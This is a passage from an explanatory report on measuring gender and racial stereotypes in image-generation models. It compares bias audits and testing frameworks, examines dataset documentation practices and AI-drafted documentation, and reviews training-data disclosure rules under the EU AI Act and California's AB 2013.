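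The labelling may also have made some models look fairer than they were. Contreras's software labelled each person as either a man or not a man, and people whose faces were hidden fell into the second group. A model that often drew surgeons from behind could therefore appear to draw more women than it did. A human reviewer's labels matched the software's on 135 of 140 pictures, so the overall effect was probably small.

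Sufian and colleagues ranked five downloadable models and found that the order depended on the characteristic measured. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest racial mix and SDXL the best gender balance. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew almost only East Asian people, except for politicians, 98% of whom looked White. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly White people in most professions, but 75% of its caregivers were Black, a pattern that no reasonable choice of reference would justify.

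SDXL was the most balanced of five models in one study and the most skewed of four in another. The studies compared it with different models on different occupations, and one used people to label the pictures while the other used DeepFace. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also hard to reconcile. Sufian and colleagues' annotators labeled 60% to 85% of the people in most professions as White, while Mucher and colleagues found a smaller share of White people than in the US census. Mucher's team used a faster version of the model, asked for identity-card photographs and chose occupations partly for their racial makeup. Any of these choices could have caused the difference, and finding out which would require changing them one at a time.

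OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4, so these audits describe models that many people no longer use. Gupta and Brown's results are a reason not to assume that the replacements are fairer.

### THUMB cards and the case for a standard test

If the choice of measure can determine a test's result, testers need a reason for choosing one. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that testers base that choice on how people will use the pictures. They presented their THUMB cards at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Each card describes one use of an image model, the harms that gender bias could cause in that use, and the tests that could detect them.

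They drew up three examples, one each for police sketches, public health and media campaigns, and classroom or game illustrations. The table summarizes the first.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Police generate a suspect's face from a witness's description, and the picture may influence the investigation |
| Scenario | A description that doesn't mention gender usually produces a man |
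| Example of harm | Sample pictures in which men look aggressive and women look submissive or wear revealing clothes |
| Possible harms | Officers assume the suspect is male; the model follows descriptions of women less accurately; some pictures are degrading |
| Tests | Count women and men; look for links between gender and crime in the embeddings; check whether pictures of women match their descriptions as well as pictures of men; repeat with other wordings and random starting points |

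The card for classroom pictures requires less testing. Counting women and men across the relevant prompts may be enough, with further tests if the pictures later reach a wider public. The three levels of testing follow the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act.

The proposal responds to an imbalance in the research. Luna and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated pictures, from papers published between 2023 and 2025. In 28, the tester predicts or records the gender of the people shown and then compares the results. Only three compare embeddings, and seven measure other consequences, such as how often a filter flags pictures of women as sexual. A police force that relied on the most common kind of test might learn that a model draws too many male suspects but miss that it draws female suspects inaccurately.

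Luna and colleagues reject the idea of a single test for every use, and they treat the harms on each card as hypotheses. They say that nobody has yet tried the whole procedure with working auditors. Two problems seem likely. A developer could describe a harmless use and choose an easy test, although the card would put that choice in writing. The maker of a general image generator can't write a card for everything its customers might do, so the cards suit a company that builds one product, such as a tool for making textbook illustrations, better than they suit OpenAI or Google.

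Contreras argues for standard tests because outsiders can compare models and follow progress only if the prompts and scoring are identical. The spread among the 13 models supports this. If one company's model can produce close to equal numbers of women and men, a rival can't easily claim that a large skew is unavoidable. Outsiders couldn't use this argument against the rival if each company had filled in its card using its own prompts.

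Developers can tune a model to a standard test if they know its prompts. For this reason, Contreras didn't publish the full set, so other researchers can't check the unpublished prompts for hidden cues about gender. Everyone who uses a single score also has to accept the same reference distribution.

Both approaches can use the same pictures. Testers could run a common set of prompts on every model at several guidance scales, then publish the counts for each prompt, the settings they used and the labelling errors they found. A school making careers posters and a publisher illustrating today's workforce could then apply their own references and limits to those counts. They would still need other tests for harms that counts can't show. The police force would need the most extra tests, since a sketch that looks nothing like the woman a witness described could send officers after the wrong person.

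## Dataset documentation in practice and in law, 2021–2026

Testing can show a publisher that a model draws few female engineers, but not why. Finding the cause requires a record of the training data. By 2019, researchers had proposed several formats for such a record, but dataset makers did not have to use them. The European Union and California have since made some disclosure compulsory, although neither requires developers to count the people in their training images.

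### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, lets people describe a dataset on a page called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 58.2% had a card, and almost half of those cards were empty, so 30.9% of the datasets had any documentation. The documented datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

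Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The study doesn't show whether good cards attract users or makers write better cards once a dataset becomes popular.

A card can have something in every section and still document little. The table combines section lengths from those 100 popular cards with results from *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), which checked 321 cards for content that at least partly matched each section's purpose.

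| Section | Share of text in the 100 most downloaded cards (%) | Documented in the 321 cards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 36.2 | 68 |
| Structure, such as file formats | 33.6 | 67 |
| Creation, including sources and labelling | Not stated | 17 |
| Considerations: social impact, biases, limitations | 2.1 | 9 |
| Additional information, such as the licence | Not stated | 46 |

Dataset makers wrote the most about what a programmer needs to load the files and the least about social impact, biases and limitations, which someone looking for stereotypes needs to know about. Those three topics together made up 2.1% of the text, or about 21 words in a 1,000-word dataset card.

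Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, found a similar pattern on four websites. They checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against a list based mainly on the datasheet questions. Ninety-five pages listed tasks people had already used the data for. Only three mentioned biases or possibly offensive content, and two named uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information about consent. Some of the missing facts may have been in research papers, but a developer who relied on the download page wouldn't have seen them.

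The websites influenced what dataset makers wrote. Every dataset on two of the sites had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Makers usually filled in the fields that a site's form included. More makers would probably write about bias if a site added a question about it, though their answers might not be good.

Those figures describe datasets from 2023 or earlier. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) surveyed models instead. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its training data. Only 39.35% of the lists generated for Hugging Face models had any dataset information, although the share was 64.93% among models whose page referred to a research paper. For most of these models, someone investigating a stereotype couldn't tell from the list which dataset card to read.

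### What practitioners made of the datasheet questions

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed each person before and after. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write the questions.

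The participants already kept some records, but these were scattered across wikis, slides, emails and code comments. Several considered the code that produced a dataset to be its best documentation. Readers can learn from code that a program deleted 50,000 pictures, but seldom why someone thought those pictures were unsuitable.

Participants mostly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should. When asked if there were tasks their data should never be used for, five answered with some version of "no". Others found it hard to imagine future uses. The interviewers had to prompt people, some more than once, before they connected the questions with possible harm. One participant said "nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork" to explain the lack of enthusiasm.

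This casts some doubt on the view that answering such questions by hand makes people reflect on their assumptions, though a few participants did say the exercise had made them think. All 14 received the questions in a single document after their datasets existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues had wanted makers to read many of the questions before collecting any data. The study therefore shows how people react to a long form at the end of a project, and it covers only one company.

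Heger and colleagues recommend giving dataset makers more concrete guidance on how their data's characteristics can cause harm. On a form for captioned photographs, for instance, makers might report the share of women among the pictured engineers before answering whether the data could lead to stereotyping. Participants also wanted software to fill in as many answers as possible.

### How clients shape the record

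The people who label pictures often work for a different company from the one that trains the model. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) spent several weeks at two such firms, one in Buenos Aires that employed young people from slums and one in Sofia that worked with refugees. They also interviewed managers elsewhere and engineers at companies that ordered this kind of work, for a total of 30 interviews.

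In one project, a Western European maker of identity-checking systems ordered pictures of faces from the Sofia firm in five groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The firm's founder thought it "very debatable" that these groups could classify people around the world, but the firm collected the pictures as ordered. A datasheet could list the five groups and the number of faces in each without recording that the client had chosen the groups or that the supplier had doubts about them.

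Clients also influenced whether anyone kept records. Some treated details of the work as confidential because they might reveal a future product. Record-keeping also cost money. An employee of the Buenos Aires firm said that if a client bought 80 hours of work, spending 20 of them on documentation wasn't profitable. An intern assessing the Sofia firm's practices said the firm would document its work more openly if a client demanded it, but she had never heard of one doing so.

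The records the firms did keep served other purposes. The Buenos Aires firm noted who was responsible for each mistake, even if someone had corrected it before the client noticed. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) found that project documents at outsourcing companies often served as proof that workers had followed the client's instructions. Such a file could show that an annotator had wrongly labelled a woman "Latin American", but not why the client wanted that label.

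Miceli and colleagues want documentation to cover the relationships and assumptions behind a dataset as well as its contents, and they want everyone in the production chain to contribute. Such documentation would have captured the founder's doubts, but it would be hard to achieve without outside pressure, since workers at the bottom of the chain have little reason to criticise a client in writing. Several of their interviewees thought regulation would give companies the incentive they lacked.

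*AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that datasets labelled by crowds of online workers tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.384), and suggests this is because nobody oversaw the work centrally.

### Google's Data Cards

In 2022, Google researchers Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson introduced Data Cards, which summarise a dataset for readers with different levels of expertise. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the cards focus on where the data came from, how its makers collected it, how representative it is and what ethical questions it raises. The main difference from a datasheet is that a card takes each subject at three levels of detail:

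1. An overview question that suits almost any dataset, such as whether it includes sensitive characteristics like gender.
2. A more specific question, such as whether the makers collected that information on purpose.
3. A request for reasons, such as why they included gender and what alternatives they considered.

A manager can stop after the first answer, while someone testing for stereotypes can read on to the third. Google published one of these cards for a set of annotations covering 100,000 pictures from its Open Images dataset. Annotators recorded whether each person's appearance was predominantly feminine or masculine, or unclear. Google described this as perceived gender presentation, not gender identity, and said it didn't condone using the labels to build gender classifiers. A reader can therefore use the labels to compare a model's errors between groups, knowing that the labels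 are guesses from appearance.

Google researchers also produced the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for planning a card. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that participants get fixed roles and clear tasks because the aim is to improve the dataset. Someone pictured in a dataset could use a session to ask for a clearer card, but probably not to stop the project.

### The Croissant format

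Datasheets and Data Cards consist mostly of prose, so it is hard to search thousands of them for, say, every dataset whose annotators all lived in one country. Croissant, a metadata format introduced in 2024, puts this information into named fields that software can read. Hugging Face and the dataset sites Kaggle and OpenML support it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required the format's "responsible AI" fields for all dataset submissions in 2026.

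*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) divides the format into 10 core fields and 20 responsible AI fields. The table shows a few of them, with invented entries for a collection of wedding photographs. The third column gives the share of 102 dataset papers in which the researchers found the information.

| Field | Invented entry | Found in papers (%) | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
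| url | A link to the files | 96 | Whether the link works |
| license | CC BY 4.0 | 24 | Whether this is a standard licence, but not whether the photographers agreed to it |
| annotationsPerItem | 3 | 57 | The number of labels per picture, if the makers published every annotator's answer |
| annotatorDemographics | 12 women and 8 men, all in Kenya | 43 | Only that the field isn't empty |
| personalSensitiveInformation | Faces; clothing that suggests a religion | 30 | Whether pictures contain faces, but not whether the couples consented |
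| dataBiases | Few same-sex couples; captions call some wedding clothes "costumes" | 74 | How often "costume" appears, but not whether the word is demeaning |

A program would also accept "none known" as a complete answer to the question about biases. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* notes that counting filled fields can likewise make AI bills of materials look better than they are.

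The 74% figure for known biases is much higher than the figures for dataset cards. Research papers have more room than cards, and Arda and colleagues chose these 102 papers by hand, mostly from popular datasets. In another 500 papers, an AI model found a statement about biases in 49%, but nobody checked its answers. A paper counted if it had even one sentence about biases.

### Answers drafted by AI

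Many dataset makers dislike writing documentation, but they could have an AI model draft it. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in all 30 fields for each paper. At least three people then checked each answer against the paper, and they rated the answer fully correct 83.4% of the time. The corrected answers became the reference for scoring other systems.

The researchers worried that this reference might favour the model that wrote the first draft, so they repeated the process for ten papers, starting with drafts by GPT-5.4. The table gives three models' scores on those papers; a perfect score is 1.

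| Model being scored | People had corrected Sonnet 4.5's drafts | People had corrected GPT-5.4's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

Each of the two drafting models scored far higher when people had started from its answers. The ranking of the other systems hardly changed, so the benchmark still works for comparing those. The reviewers followed a detailed procedure and knew that an AI model had written the drafts, but they still kept much of what they were given. A busy dataset maker reviewing AI-drafted documentation would probably check less carefully. Newer models may write better drafts, but this problem comes from how people review them.

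The reviewers' agreement also varied by field. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.96 on whether a dataset was still being updated and 0.45 on how its makers had checked label quality. The second question requires interpretation, as do most questions about stereotypes, so makers would do better to answer questions about stereotypes before they see an AI model's draft.

### Training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

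Companies that sell access to their models usually don't publish their training datasets, so there is no dataset card to assess. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the companies disclose. Twelve of the questions concern how a company acquired its data, and five concern properties of the data, such as its size. The table gives the share of those questions on which selected companies earned a point.

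| Company and model | Data acquisition (%) | Data properties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92 | 0 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58 | 40 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 |

Without IBM, the averages would fall to 25% and about 8%. Midjourney's model was the only image generator in the index, and it earned no points on the 34 questions about data, computing power and other resources. The researchers had contacted two other companies with image generators, but Stability AI didn't reply and Adobe declined to take part. Google's and OpenAI's scores are for models that produce text, so they aren't direct evidence about those companies' image models.

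The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop may partly reflect changes to the questions, since 55 were new, only nine were unchanged and the researchers had made some stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

The index is a better guide to general openness than to stereotypes. Its questions about data properties cover size, languages, subject areas, outside access and whether someone else could rebuild the dataset, but not who appears in the pictures, so a company could earn every point without revealing whether its training photographs of engineers included any women.

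### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's guidelines count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, so the requirement covers large image generators. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, contains the compulsory form for the summary and explains how to fill it in.

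| Part of the template | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider and model; the kinds of data, such as text or images; a broad size range for each; the types of content |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links |
| Private datasets from others | Whether the provider licensed data from rights holders, and a general description of other private data |
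| Web crawling | Names of the crawlers, when they ran, the kinds of website and the domains that supplied the most content |
| User data | Whether the provider used material from customers of its own services |
| Synthetic data | Whether AI models produced any of the data, and which models |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright holders' refusals and to remove illegal content |

The template does not require a breakdown of the people pictured, but two parts of it could help someone investigate stereotypes. If a provider names a public dataset, outsiders can count how many of the engineers pictured in it are women. If the provider crawled the web itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. If several stock-photo sites appear near the top, a reader could search them for "engineer". The results would be a rough guide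 at best, because the provider may have filtered the pictures or rewritten the captions.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many of those models may be obsolete before their data has to be described. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

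### The EU's bias examination for high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act, Article 10, deals directly with bias, but only in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of such a system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Under strict conditions, a provider may use sensitive information such as race to look for bias.

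The Act's requirements here are close to what the first datasheet proposal recommended. Its list of required technical documents uses the word "datasheets" for descriptions of the training data, covering where the data came from, how the provider selected it and how people labelled it. But these documents are for regulators, and the public has no general right to read them.

An ordinary image generator used for advertisements or school posters doesn't count as high-risk, so Article 10 wouldn't require its developer to look for stereotypes, even if the model drew every nurse as a woman. The article would, however, require a company that sold a tool for judging candidates' video interviews to examine whether its training videos could make the tool treat women unfairly.

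The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. Until then, nobody can use Article 10 to assess how well these examinations work.

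### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to the public in California that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. The table groups these topics by what they could reveal about stereotypes.

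| Topics in the law | What an answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | A great deal if it names a public dataset, otherwise little |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Whether the developer considered pictures of people at all |
| Number of data points; their types | For labelled data, the kinds of label, such as gender |
| Copyright status; purchase or licensing | Whether pictures came from, say, a stock-photo agency |
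| Personal information; combined consumer information | Little, because photographs of people often contain personal information |
| Cleaning and other processing | Whether filters removed sexual pictures, which can also remove women |
| When the developer collected the data; when it first used them | Whether the pictures are recent |
| Use of synthetic data | Whether the model learned from another model's pictures or captions |

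The law allows a range for the number of data points and doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through other laws, such as the one against unfair business practices.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, names OpenAI and Anthropic among several leading companies that were working to comply. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, instead sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the state was taking its property, forcing it to speak and enforcing rules too vague to follow.

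On 4 March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. In its appeal that May, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). As of July, CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year, and developers had to comply in the meantime.

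### What three published descriptions reveal

The data descriptions in image models' published cards, though not written for the California law, show how much the usefulness of a short summary depends on its detail. OpenAI's list of general sources for ChatGPT Images 2.5 touches on several of the twelve topics, but a reader could learn little from it except that customers' material may have influenced the model. Google's card for Imagen 4 is no more specific about sources, but its mention of AI-written captions is more useful. Someone investigating why Imagen draws a certain occupation as male would know to ask how those captions describe people in that occupation.

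The original Stable Diffusion card was the most useful of the three because its developers named a public dataset, which let Seshadri and colleagues search the training captions. A longer account of purposes and cleaning methods wouldn't have let them do that. For finding stereotypes, the most useful information in any of these summaries is the name of a dataset that outsiders can open, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to use such a dataset.

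### The case against disclosure

Developers' main objection is that their choice of training data is a trade secret. xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP replies that xAI is claiming information it obtained from other people as its own property. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since a company can gain an advantage by choosing public material well, and a rival with the full list could copy the selection without doing the same work.

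The laws require much less than the full list of disclosures. California accepts a high-level summary with approximate sizes, and the EU template leaves out the exact mixture of sources. IBM met all 34 of the index's requirements on data, computing and other resources, including naming its licensed sources, and still sells its models. But IBM's customers are mainly businesses, which may value such information more than Midjourney's customers do. IBM's example therefore shows that disclosure is possible, but doesn't show that it would cost other companies as little.

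The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting California, argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about systems that influence the information people see. On this view, the problem would remain if those companies could decide what counts as secret. The argument is convincing for facts that affect users, such as whether an image model was trained mostly on photographs from one country, but weaker for technical details that only a competitor could use.

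Copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from describing their training data, according to Wan and colleagues, who note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Even a developer that believes its training was legal has reason to fear the cost of proving it in court. A list of sources can help photographers find out whether a company used their work. Supporters of disclosure regard this as a benefit, and one stated aim of the EU summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

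Both objections apply less to the information most useful for finding stereotypes. A company could report the share of women among the engineers in its training pictures without naming a website, photographer or partner, and a competitor would learn very little from the figure.

That leaves the objection that the datasets are too large to describe. Nobody can look through a billion pictures, and labelling everyone in them by apparent gender or race would introduce many errors and might invade their privacy. But a company could estimate the figure from a sample. With 400 randomly chosen pictures of engineers, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points:

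1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

Doing the same for the 62 occupations in Seshadri and colleagues' study would take 24,800 pictures. At ten seconds each, one person could sort them in about 69 hours.
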